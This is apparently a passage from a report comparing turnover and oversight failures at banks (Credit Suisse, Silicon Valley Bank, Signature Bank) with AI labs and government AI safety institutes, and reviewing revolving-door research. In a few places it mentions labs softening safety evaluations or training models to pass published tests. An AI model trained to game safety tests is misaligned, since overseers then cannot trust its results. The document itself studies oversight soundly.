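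The bank's whole risk department also had high turnover, with 37 of its 94 managing directors leaving between 2019 and March 2021, most of them involuntarily. Counted from January 2019, that is about 20% a year, no higher than the rate that SignalFire's data imply for Meta's entire workforce, so the figure alone would not have caused alarm. The bank filled about 80% of the vacancies by promoting its own staff, which kept up the number of managing directors while their average experience fell.

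Even so, the bank's systems kept flagging the risk. They produced two main figures for each client. "Potential exposure" estimated how much the bank could lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the most extreme possibilities, and "scenario exposure" estimated the loss in a simulated market crash.

| Date | What the bank knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was more than ten times its $20 million limit | Asked the business whether it was comfortable with the margins; the business was |
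| July to September 2020 | Scenario exposure reached $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | Switched to a milder simulated crash, which still put Archegos at nearly twice the limit |
| Late September 2020 | A new committee on risky clients reviewed Archegos | Set no deadline and did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months |
| January to February 2021 | Credit staff lowered Archegos's rating | Raised both limits, to $50 million and $500 million |
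| February 2021 | The margin rules for Archegos's other account would require $3 billion more | Proposed gentler rules, worth about $1.3 billion, which Archegos ignored |
| March 2021 | Archegos's swaps were worth $20 billion, four times the next-largest client's | Planned to request $250 million if talks stalled, but never collected it; paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its spare margin |

Staff discounted the first figure because the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and the new numbers were so erratic that risk staff came to treat a breach as a likely error. Experienced testers are valuable partly because they know which results to distrust, but here distrust led staff to miss a real danger. They had less excuse for ignoring the second figure, which they considered more useful.

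In September 2020 the analyst who covered Archegos in the independent credit department complained to his supervisor that everyone in the other unit whom he would "trust to have a backbone" had gone, and that a salesman who was still learning the job now ran it. The two raised their concerns with the unit, which assured them that it was making progress. More senior risk staff did not press the matter urgently. The bank's most senior executive for the business and its most senior executive for risk could not recall hearing of Archegos until 24 March 2021, two days before it defaulted.

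Credit Suisse had also recently made similar mistakes with another hedge fund, Malachite, and lost $214 million when it defaulted in March 2020. The bank's internal auditors found that staff had given too little attention to breached limits, that margins were fixed when they should have risen with the risk, and that the standard simulated crashes had missed risks specific to Malachite. In response, the bank created its committee on risky clients, which had Archegos on the agenda at its first meeting.

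Very little of the lesson had been forgotten, because it was recent and in writing, and the same credit analyst covered both clients. But when the bank searched for other clients with similar concentrated positions, it left out swaps like those of Archegos because they were less complex. The new committee may even have made things worse, because its members assumed that a risk they had discussed was under control. Better records would not have helped much. The bank needed someone in the unit who was willing to upset the client, and senior managers who would support that person.

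The change of head cannot explain the whole loss. Credit Suisse had cut the margins in 2019, while the new head's predecessor was still alive, and the managers above the new head received weekly reports on Archegos. But the new head did make some important decisions. When software engineers told him in February 2021 that the existing rules would require another $3 billion, he asked for less strict rules, and the committee found no evidence that he passed the figure on to the independent risk staff. The committee declined to guess how much of the loss earlier action would have prevented.

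This case avoids one problem with the evidence from AI labs, where people may resign because of the same failings that later lead to an accident. Here the vacancy came from an accidental death, not from how the bank was run. But the bank chose the successor, and a bank that took risk more seriously would probably have chosen someone else. The harm therefore came more from that choice than from the vacancy.

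### The empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. The previous one gave up the role in April 2022 and left the bank in October. The bank announced her successor in January 2023 and collapsed on 10 March, a day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion.

The gap in the chief risk officer role came at a bad time for Silicon Valley Bank. Its deposits had roughly tripled during the technology boom, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when US interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Most of its deposits were also above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. A chief risk officer might have argued during those months for protecting the bank against further rises in rates, or for raising money before it was desperate.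 The next chief risk officer had only about two months in the job before the bank failed.

The vacancy may not have caused the bank to fail. One view is that such vacancies are not rare. Few people are qualified to run risk at a bank of that size, and they usually have jobs already, so a search can take many months. Judging how dangerous a gap is would require knowing how many banks had similar gaps and came to no harm, but people rarely look into an empty post at a bank that survives.

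The official reviews mainly blamed other causes. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement. It found that executives had failed to manage basic risks from interest rates and withdrawals, that the board had failed to hold them to account, and that the Fed's own supervisors had acted too weakly. The US Government Accountability Office also cited a risky business strategy and poor risk management.

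The timing supports these conclusions. The bank had bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021 and had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, so the danger built up while it still had a chief risk officer. At most, the vacancy could have made the bank less likely to correct course in 2022.

One of the bank's decisions that year closely resembles what happened at Credit Suisse. When its model showed too much interest-rate risk, the bank changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. This lowered the measured risk, but the bank still held the same bonds. A chief risk officer is the obvious person to object to such a change. It is impossible to know whether this bank's officer would have objected, since the bank had tolerated breaches of its limits for years while it had one.

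The former officer stayed until October, so for about half of the gap the bank could still have asked her what she knew. But she no longer held the post that gave her the standing to challenge the other executives, and they may have had little reason to ask her.

### What carries over to AI labs

The most useful lesson from the two failed banks is that staff at both responded to an unwelcome result by finding a more lenient way to measure the risk. Credit Suisse also raised its limits. A lab approaching a launch date could do the same by repeating an evaluation under easier conditions or reinterpreting a threshold. It would have more room to do so, because most AI thresholds are less precise than a bank's limits. Credit Suisse's staff explained away an exposure more than 25 times a limit set in dollars, and OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is much more open to interpretation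 because its baseline is unmeasured.

A new head of safety is in a weak position to win that argument, particularly one who comes from the product side and remains close to former colleagues. Long service at a company is poor evidence that a candidate is suitable. Credit Suisse's new head of risk had worked at the bank for 20 years but had no experience of the job. AI companies also often fill safety posts from within, which may work well if the person has done similar work before.

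The evidence on reporting lines also has some bearing on OpenAI. In Aebi and colleagues' study, banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worse. Since the merger of July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety has been further from the board than those officers were. Still, this is one result from one crisis, and a separate reporting line is not enough. In the Archegos case, Credit Suisse's credit risk department was independent of the business but still accepted most of the business's excuses.

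The effect sizes found for banks don't carry over to AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli measured the harm to a bank's own shareholders, who have a reason to want strong controls even if regulators don't insist on them. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people with no connection to the company, so its investors have less reason to pay for a strong safety team. Comparing AI companies with each other would also be hard. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 banks and the other studies covered hundreds, and a financial crisis tested all of them at once. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and most of the harms their safety teams exist to prevent have not happened.

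Large US banks must have a chief risk officer, and examiners visit regularly and can ask why the post is empty. OpenAI had no such examiners during the gap in leadership of its Preparedness team, which lasted longer than Silicon Valley Bank's gap without a chief risk officer. Banking rules did not prevent either of the failures described here, which is a reason not to expect too much from copying them, but they did produce the records that let outsiders work out what had gone wrong.

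The youth of the AI safety profession may matter most. A bank that loses its chief risk officer can hire someone who has done the same job elsewhere and been through at least one crisis. Hardly anyone in AI has led a safety team for more than a few years, and no one has been through an AI disaster on the scale of a banking crisis. Berger and Udell worried about banks in which a growing share of loan officers had never seen a bust. In AI safety, nearly everyone, even the most experienced people, lacks the equivalent experience.

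Berger and Udell suggested two ways for banks to deal with this. Banks could give junior staff more practice with failing loans early in their careers, and they could assign their more experienced staff to loans that had long been free of trouble, where warning signs would be harder to spot. A lab could easily copy the first by putting new safety staff on its incident investigations, including minor ones. The second would take more discipline, because the lab would have to keep some of its best people on safeguards that appear to be working while the rest of the company focuses on the latest emergency.

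## Staff shortages and changes in government oversight bodies

A bank examiner can ask why the chief risk officer's post is empty, but she needs to know the bank fairly well to notice subtler changes. Examiners also leave, and agencies reassign them or fail to replace them. An AI developer could therefore keep its whole safety team and still have to explain its old decisions and promises to officials who had never heard of them. Two US bank failures in March 2023 are the best-documented examples of this problem, because the agencies involved recorded how many posts were vacant and when delays occurred. Both banks were growing fast, which made any gap in supervision more dangerous than at a stable firm.

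### The handover at Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divides the banks it supervises by size. One group of examiners covers regional banks, with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets, and another covers larger banks, which must meet stricter rules. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in December 2020. The two groups agreed that the regional team would finish its annual ratings of the bank and hand it over in July 2021.

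*Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2023) reports that the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more staff in March 2021 for the new team that would supervise the bank. The Federal Reserve Board approved six for that year and six for the next. The team reached full strength only in August 2022, more than a year after the bank formally moved to its supervision. In that time, the bank's assets grew from about $161 billion to $211 billion.

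The inspector general found no evidence that the new examiners had joined any examination of the bank before the handover. There was no guidance for such a move because this was the first bank to make one since the stricter rules came in after the 2008 crisis. Officials also worried about appearing to apply those rules to the bank before it had to meet them. That concern was legitimate, but the new examiners could have sat in on the old team's reviews without imposing any new requirements.

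The previous team had rated the bank's liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, as "Strong" every year from 2017 to 2021. By November 2021 the new examiners had found that the bank managed this risk poorly, and they were considering a rating of "Deficient" for its governance. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, officials decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade, since the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They waited for another examination and issued the lower rating in August 2022. An informal enforcement agreement was meant to follow, but it was still a draft when the bank failed.

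The new examiners brought a fresh and more accurate view, much as newcomers do in March's simulation, but the old team's judgment stayed in place after that team had left. A few months of joint work might have let the two teams argue about the rating before either had committed to it.

The new team also ran out of time to fully review the bank's interest-rate risk, which contributed most to its failure. In November 2022 the team told the bank that its interest-rate model was unreliable. Some members had proposed a full review, but the team had found serious problems elsewhere and dealt with those first. It scheduled the review for May 2023, but the bank failed that March.

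The handover was only one of several reasons for the slow response. Before it, the regional team had too few people and little experience of large banks, and the Fed cancelled five examinations of the bank during the pandemic. Examiners spent 6,872 hours on the bank in 2020, fewer than in 2019, although its assets had grown by nearly half. In 2022 the new team spent 24,719 hours. Fed board staff also missed the problem in their quality checks. In 2022 they rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised how the team had handled the transition.

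### Empty posts on the Signature Bank team

Signature Bank of New York failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. Its main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC had assigned a permanent team to the bank, and reported in a review of its own work (FDIC, 2023) that this team had at least one vacancy 60% of the time between 2017 and the bank's failure, and that 17 different people had served on it. The team had three authorised posts in 2017, five from 2018 to 2021 and seven in 2022.

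Those posts add up to about 32 years of work, so the 17 people averaged less than two years each on the team, even if every post was always filled. Some had joined only in late 2022, which lowers the average. FDIC officials thought it took at least six months to get to know a bank of this size, so a typical examiner spent at least a quarter of their time on the team learning about it.

The shortage went well beyond one team. The FDIC's New York office had 61 positions for large-bank examiners, and an average of 40% of these positions had been vacant or filled by temporary staff since 2020. Permanent examiners had to stop their own work to train the temporary staff, which reduced how much the temporary staff eased the shortage.

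The leader of the FDIC's Signature Bank team had a five-year contract, which ended in late 2021, just after the bank had more than doubled in size. The FDIC advertised the post twice around that time but found no qualified applicant. It gave the job to a supervisor who kept his existing duties, and an experienced examiner took over only in September 2022.

The FDIC said that vacancies and skill gaps had made the team's work late, lowered its quality and delayed the discovery of weaknesses at the bank. The delays are easy to see in the FDIC's records.

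| Step | Normal time | What happened at Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a review of one topic and discuss it with managers | 50 to 60 days | 24 of 36 reviews took 100 days or more |
| Send the bank a formal letter about it | 45 more days | 18 of 36 letters took longer |
| Issue the annual report for 2020 | 152 days (median for similar banks) | 323 days |
| Issue the annual report for 2021 | 167 days (median for similar banks) | 347 days |

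In March 2022 the New York office lent the team experienced examiners to review how the bank was run. They found basic failings that officials thought had probably existed for years without earlier teams noticing. The examiners told the bank's managers about the failings in May, but the office held back its letter about them until it had finished the overdue annual report for 2021. That report came out in December and called the board's oversight satisfactory. The letter followed in January 2023 and was much more critical. The bank's answers were due on 9 March, and it asked for more time, but regulators closed the bank on 12 March.

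Staffing explains only part of this. The office chose to send its findings in strict order, and a fully staffed team could have made the same choice. The FDIC thought the bank's root problem was poor management, and its examiners had known since 2019 that the bank handled liquidity badly. They could have lowered its management rating in 2021 but did not. However, the borrowed examiners quickly found what less experienced teams had apparently missed at the same bank, which is good evidence that experience mattered.

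The FDIC inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* recommended that the agency rethink how it attracts, keeps and allocates examiners. The federal website that tracks such recommendations lists this one as still open.

### The AI institutes in late 2026

Nobody has published a comparable account of a government AI body. The UK and US announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the EU opened its AI Office in early 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as of October 2024, and its staff figures for the UK and US bodies are still the clearest available. None of the three appears to publish its turnover rate or the share of its staff on fixed-term contracts or secondment (a loan from another employer).

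| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About a dozen in October 2024 | Dozens of researchers in October 2024 | No figure |
| Money | $10 million a year in 2026 | About $80 million a year in 2026 | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Main work | Testing models and developing standards | Testing models and research | Enforcing the EU's AI rules, and testing |
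| Power to regulate | No | No | Yes |
| Change of name | 2025 and 2026 | 2025 | None known |

The US body has been the least stable. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026, its new director, Collin Burns, left after less than a week. He had worked at Anthropic, which was in conflict with the Trump administration. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, according to *The Washington Post*'s sources, officials pushed him out for this reason.

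His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody had given a reason when Collins (2026) wrote *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. Arvind Raman, who directs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A developer negotiating access with the centre would have dealt with three heads between April and July, the last of whom also ran a much larger agency.

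The centre still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would let politics influence the centre's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems.

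Not publishing assessments could hurt continuity as well as openness. A published assessment stays available to former staff, other institutes and the centre's future recruits. If the results exist only in internal files, newcomers depend much more on colleagues who can find and explain them.

Responsibility for AI has also shifted within the White House. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, left in March. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the AI portfolio and a task force with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. It is unclear how much of the centre's earlier work will reach that task force. As Сизов pointed out, the White House had already left the centre off the list of agencies in a July programme on AI and cybersecurity, a subject the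 centre was supposed to assess.

The UK's AI Safety Institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in early 2025. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, treat this and the first American renaming as signs that governments were moving away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. But they also count the UK institute among the evaluators that have gained more access to unreleased models, so a new name is weak evidence that an institute has lost staff or dropped its tests. The UK institute has about eight times the American centre's funding and can probably afford to employ several people who know how to run the same test.

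The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis than either institute because it enforces a law, so its duties do not depend on one government's interest in the subject. But its staff still have to remember what each developer promised them. Losing an official who knows a company's past answers could do more harm there than at an institute that only advises, since the office may have to prove that the company broke the rules.

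### Federal chief AI officers

US federal agencies also have chief AI officers, who manage the government's own use of AI. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order expanding these posts but kept the posts. Their purpose changed, however. Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, found that the officers' council was set up to coordinate AI governance, whereas the Trump administration has concentrated on getting agencies to adopt AI faster.

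There seems to be no reliable count of how many of these officers have left since January 2025. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had, but calculating a turnover rate would also require the number who stayed and the dates the others left. Individual cases show only that some terms are short. Lisa Einstein, for example, resigned as chief AI officer of the federal cybersecurity agency in February 2025 after about six months, according to *Departure of GM’s AI Chief Could Portend More*.

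### What pay, contracts and politics each take away

An agency with low pay mostly loses the people whose skills other employers want. The American centre's whole budget would cover only 18 salaries like the one OpenAI offered its next head of preparedness, with nothing left for computing. Most testers earn far less than that, but the first people an institute loses are still likely to be those best at drawing out a model's full ability. They tend to leave one at a time, which gives colleagues a chance to learn from them. A separate question is whether officials go easier on a lab where they hope to work.

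Higher pay might not be enough to keep staff. Members of the FDIC's Signature team left for private firms and other regulators, but some moved within the FDIC to jobs at the same grade that were easier or did not tie them to New York. Staff across the region knew that the team was short of people, which made recruiting harder. At a small institute, a few vacancies could likewise lead to more, because each departure adds to the work of those who remain.

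Fixed-term contracts and secondments make it harder for staff to follow up on the problems they find. Examiners began reviewing Signature Bank's management in March 2022, and the bank's written answers were due a year later. An official on a one-year secondment could have found a problem and left before the bank replied. An institute that hires its founding staff on contracts of equal length also risks losing them all at about the same time.

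An agency knows in advance when a contract will end and can plan for it. The FDIC had five years' notice that the head of the Signature team would finish in 2021, but did not advertise the job until late that year. A replacement who started six months before he left would have had time to learn about the bank from him.

Political change can take away an agency's mandate and standing even if its staff stay. After 2018, under new leadership at the Federal Reserve, examiners felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they told Silicon Valley Bank to expect an enforcement agreement on its information technology. They later dropped it, although they remembered the problem, because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Fed found it hard to judge how much the shift after 2018 had affected the bank's supervision overall.

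When the Trump administration began its mass cuts in February 2025, many recently hired federal AI staff were still on probation and therefore easy to dismiss. About a quarter of the federal job listings specific to AI had appeared since the start of 2024, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. The cuts also removed technical staff who had spent years persuading agencies to modernise, so the government lost both recent expertise and long-standing relationships.

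A law that fixed an agency's duties would protect it from some of this. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, called for more money for CAISI and for protecting its mission from "political turnover". This suggests that support for continuity need not be partisan, although the brief also called for CAISI to carry out the administration's priorities.

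Written procedures also survive a change of government, but they can help a successor who wants to get around them. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), Peterson modelled agencies that use AI to help with administrative decisions. In his model, clear rules and records make open violations easier to catch, but they also let later officials learn what will pass review. The model does not measure how often this happens, and it concerns governments' use of AI rather than their oversight of developers. Still, an institute that published every detail of its tests could face a similar problem if a developer trained its models to pass them.

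### The case for short service

Governments have good reason to accept that some technical staff will leave after a year or two. Many AI researchers would never take a career post in the civil service but might take a break from industry or academia to do public work. By 2024 the UK institute had attracted some of the world's leading AI safety experts. If it had insisted on a ten-year commitment, it would probably have failed to recruit people like Jasmine Wang, who later returned to OpenAI. Similarly, the FDIC dropped the five-year contract for team leaders among its large-bank examiners because it was putting people off.

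Recent recruits also know how developers currently build and test their models. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so an official who left a lab five years ago may be less useful for designing a new test than someone who left last month. Long familiarity can also leave a mistaken judgement in place, as the change of team at Silicon Valley Bank showed.

The time lost to turnover depends on how long newcomers take to learn the job. If it takes six months, as it did for examiners of large banks, someone on a two-year contract spends a quarter of her time learning, and someone who stays for five years spends a tenth. In a team of 12 on two-year contracts, an average of three people would be learning at any time, and the other nine would have to train them. Good researchers may be worth the lost time, but temporary posts do not guarantee good recruits. The FDIC advertised some of the Signature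 jobs as temporary, with a chance of becoming permanent, to attract qualified people, and found that this generally led to more turnover.

Short terms suit some jobs in an institute better than others. A specialist who designs a new test for biological risks can leave once two colleagues have learned to run it. The official who keeps track of what each developer has promised, and whom developers call when something goes wrong, is much harder to replace every two years. An institute could hire specialists for short terms and keep a few career officials to deal with developers, as long as the officials understand the tests well enough to notice when a result looks wrong.

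## Do moves between regulators and industry weaken oversight

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. For example, an official who tests a lab's models this year may work for that lab next year. These moves add to turnover, and they could also affect oversight before anyone leaves if officials do their work with their next job in mind.

The best evidence on this comes from outside AI. Economists have studied bank regulators, government lawyers, credit analysts and patent examiners, with conflicting results. For AI, knowing why the results differ is more useful than averaging them.

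### Two theories about the next job

The quid pro quo theory is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. This doesn't require a secret deal, because an official who just wants to avoid annoying a future employer may make much the same decisions as one who has agreed to be lenient in exchange for a job.

The rival theory is that the hope of an industry job makes officials work harder. Firms will pay for someone who understands the rules and can find problems, so an ambitious official has good reason to build that skill and show it in difficult cases. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, call this "regulatory schooling" and describe a version in which officials may favour complicated rules, because firms then pay more for people who can explain them. The revolving door could therefore distort regulation even if no official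 is lenient.

The theories make opposite predictions. If quid pro quo is common, officials who later join industry should have been more lenient than their colleagues, especially towards the firms that hired them, and fewer should leave for industry during a crackdown. If schooling matters more, the officials who left should have been tougher or more accurate than their colleagues, and a crackdown should increase industry's demand for them.

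### Evidence that industry hires skill

Lucca and colleagues collected about 35,000 CVs that current and former US bank regulators posted on a networking site. They compared moves into and out of regulation since 1988 with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a risky practice, that each agency issued in each state and year. Where and when enforcement was heavier, more regulators left for the private sector, which is the opposite of what quid pro quo predicts, and the number joining rose even more.

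This is weak evidence about any one regulator, because the study did not link individual regulators to their decisions. Banks facing a crackdown may hire people who know the rules, and those people could still be the more lenient regulators. Lucca and colleagues called their test "admittedly naïve". Their figures on length of service are easier to interpret. About 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Regulators with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others.

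deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, could connect people to decisions. They traced 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them later joined private law firms. The study had three measures of toughness: the damages the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

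As a group, the lawyers who left for law firms won higher damages but were otherwise no different from the rest. The contrast was clearer for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm in the top quarter for this work, rather than one with a middling amount, was associated with 28% higher damages and about a 7% higher likelihood of each of the other two outcomes. But among lawyers who joined these firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

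The study also covers only cases that the SEC filed. An SEC lawyer could help a company most by not filing a case at all, and the SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but never charged.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at US financial firms between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced hiring a former regulator, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors might have been expecting favours or better management. In the following quarter, firm-specific swings in its share price shrank by about 7.5% of their average size, and its debt fell relative to its assets. Neither change followed when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it.

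Shive and Forster found little sign that regulators imposed lower fines or took less action in the two years before and after the hire. They could see only public enforcement, so they concluded merely that any quid pro quo was "not flagrant". The new executive may not have caused the fall in risk. A firm that had already decided to become safer, perhaps because its regulator had insisted, might hire a former regulator to help.

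### Evidence of favours

Researchers have found favouritism mainly by looking at how people treated the firm that later hired them. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts, who judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and compared their ratings with those of other agencies. It found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but not their ratings of other firms. The inflation averaged 0.18 to 0.23 notches, or steps on the rating scale, according to an article from the University of Chicago's business school. That is equivalent to raising about one rating in five by a single step.

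The effect was larger at the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Better inventions are unlikely to explain the difference, since the office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit. The patents granted to future employers were also cited 21% to 27% less often by later patents, which suggests they were of lower quality.

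Examiners might have favoured their future employers because they already liked those firms, not because they wanted jobs there. To check this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms that could plausibly have hired an examiner but did not. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer and to firms near their old university, an area where many of them ended up working. The bias towards future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring heavily.

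In separate work, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen found that analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its public bonds generously, and attributed this to fond memories. This kinder explanation fits the patent results less well, because nostalgia should also affect examiners who stay at the patent office, and those examiners did not favour firms near their old universities.

All these studies identify people who had already left. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies people still in government. For one year after leaving, senior US federal employees may not contact their old agency on matters that concern it. The rule applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In 33 agencies, an unusually large number of employees earned just below the threshold, and some may have given up pay to avoid the restriction.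 The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and the cluster appeared there only from 2014.

Once the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the salary threshold had worse prospects outside government, and their enforcement activity increased. This is some of the best evidence for quid pro quo, because a rule change altered the lawyers' prospects. It also seems to contradict the earlier finding that lawyers who left the SEC were tougher. Both findings could be right if lawyers who hope to join a law firm bring fewer cases but fight hard in those they bring. deHaan and colleagues could observe only how hard lawyers fought in the cases they brought.

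### Why the results differ

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found both effects among the same 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's, who gave 24,406 ratings to complex securities between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrected these ratings, so Kempf could measure how accurate each analyst had been. An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank whose securities Moody's rated.

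The prospect of a bank job also seems to have made analysts work harder. Their accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when their chances of being hired rose by one standard deviation. Those chances rose when banks were recruiting or when colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year were leaving for banks. But an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's securities was more likely to be hired by that bank. According to ProMarket, analysts' accuracy on their future employer's securities began to decline in their last year at Moody's.

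Analysts rated about 100 securities each, but few from the bank that later hired them. An analyst could therefore favour that bank while doing better work on nearly all her ratings, and a study of her average performance would show only the improvement. The table compares the studies that had data on individual decisions.

| Study | Did the future employer benefit from leniency? | How others could judge the work | Result |
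|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues, SEC lawyers | Not clearly, since defence firms earn fees when the SEC is tough | Damages and charges were public | Mostly tougher |
| Kempf, all ratings | Rarely | A separate team corrected the ratings | More accurate |
| Kempf, ratings for the future employer | Yes | A separate team corrected the ratings | Less accurate in the last year |
| Cornaggia and colleagues, credit analysts | Yes | Other agencies rated the same firms | Slightly too generous |
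| Tabakovic and Wollmann, patent examiners | Yes | Citations, years later | Considerably too generous |

Leniency appears where the future employer gains from it, and it is greatest where a bad decision takes longest to become apparent. Supervisors must approve patent examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp. Wollmann suggested to Chicago Booth that private rating agencies have a stronger reason to be accurate than government offices, because customers can stop buying their reports. That may be part of the explanation, but analysts at Moody's, a private company, still made exceptions for their future employers.

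### One small pool of AI specialists

An official who oversees AI can usually guess who her next employer might be. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes a study of 495 people who moved from the US government to large listed companies. Only 128, about a quarter, joined a company in the sector they had worked on. A specialist in testing advanced AI models has much less choice, because only a few companies build them. If she oversees five labs and hopes to join one, that lab could account for a fifth of her work. Future employers accounted for a much smaller share of the Moody's analysts' ratings.

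How lenient a tester would be toward a lab that might hire her probably depends on the decision. A lab sees the results of an institute's tests, so its engineers know who found a serious flaw in their safeguards. Its safety team may want to hire that person, so the schooling theory is quite plausible for technical testing. Her position is closer to the patent examiner's when she decides whether a flaw is serious enough to delay a launch, because the whole company gains from a lenient decision and years may pass before anyone can tell that it was wrong.

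Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked on model evaluations at the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that this committee has final authority over the release of new models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as a director of both the company and the nonprofit, but the Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

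Nothing in the public record suggests that Christiano favoured OpenAI while he worked for the government. He has warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone trying to win a job there through leniency would be unlikely to say this. His appointment fits the schooling theory because OpenAI chose someone known for his expertise and his criticism. But a single case can't confirm either theory, and a company might also appoint a critic to help its reputation.

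Other people have also moved between these organisations. Jasmine Wang joined OpenAI from the UK institute, and Mikita Balesni joined it from Apollo Research. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before moving to the UK institute. These moves show how closely the organisations are connected, but they do not show bias. Showing bias would require comparing how the people who moved had treated the labs with how colleagues who stayed had treated the same labs.

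### Officials who come from industry

Institutes recruit heavily from labs, so their staff's previous jobs may affect oversight as much as their hopes for the next one. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research on SEC accountants who had previously worked for large accounting firms. An accountant who came from Deloitte, for example, was less likely to spot an error in a company's accounts if Deloitte had audited them. This happened even when the accountant had no financial interest in the firm and no continuing relationship with it.

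The bias faded as the accountants gained years of experience as regulators. At an institute whose staff stay for a year or two, many would leave before it had worn off. deHaan and colleagues found no such difference among SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms, though they had less data on them. AI testing may be more like the accountants' work than the lawyers'. A former lab researcher might accept her old employer's method of measuring a risk because she learned the job using it, and so miss what it leaves out.

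An institute could reduce this problem without giving up the expertise. A tester who came from a lab could explain how its systems work while a colleague from elsewhere decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### The one-year rule for bank examiners

A cooling-off period bars people who leave a post from taking certain jobs or contacting their former employer for a time. Most US cooling-off rules restrict only contact, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012). Under these rules, a former official can work for a company but can't lobby her old colleagues on its behalf. Senior bank examiners and officials who buy goods and services for the government also face legal limits on which jobs they can take.

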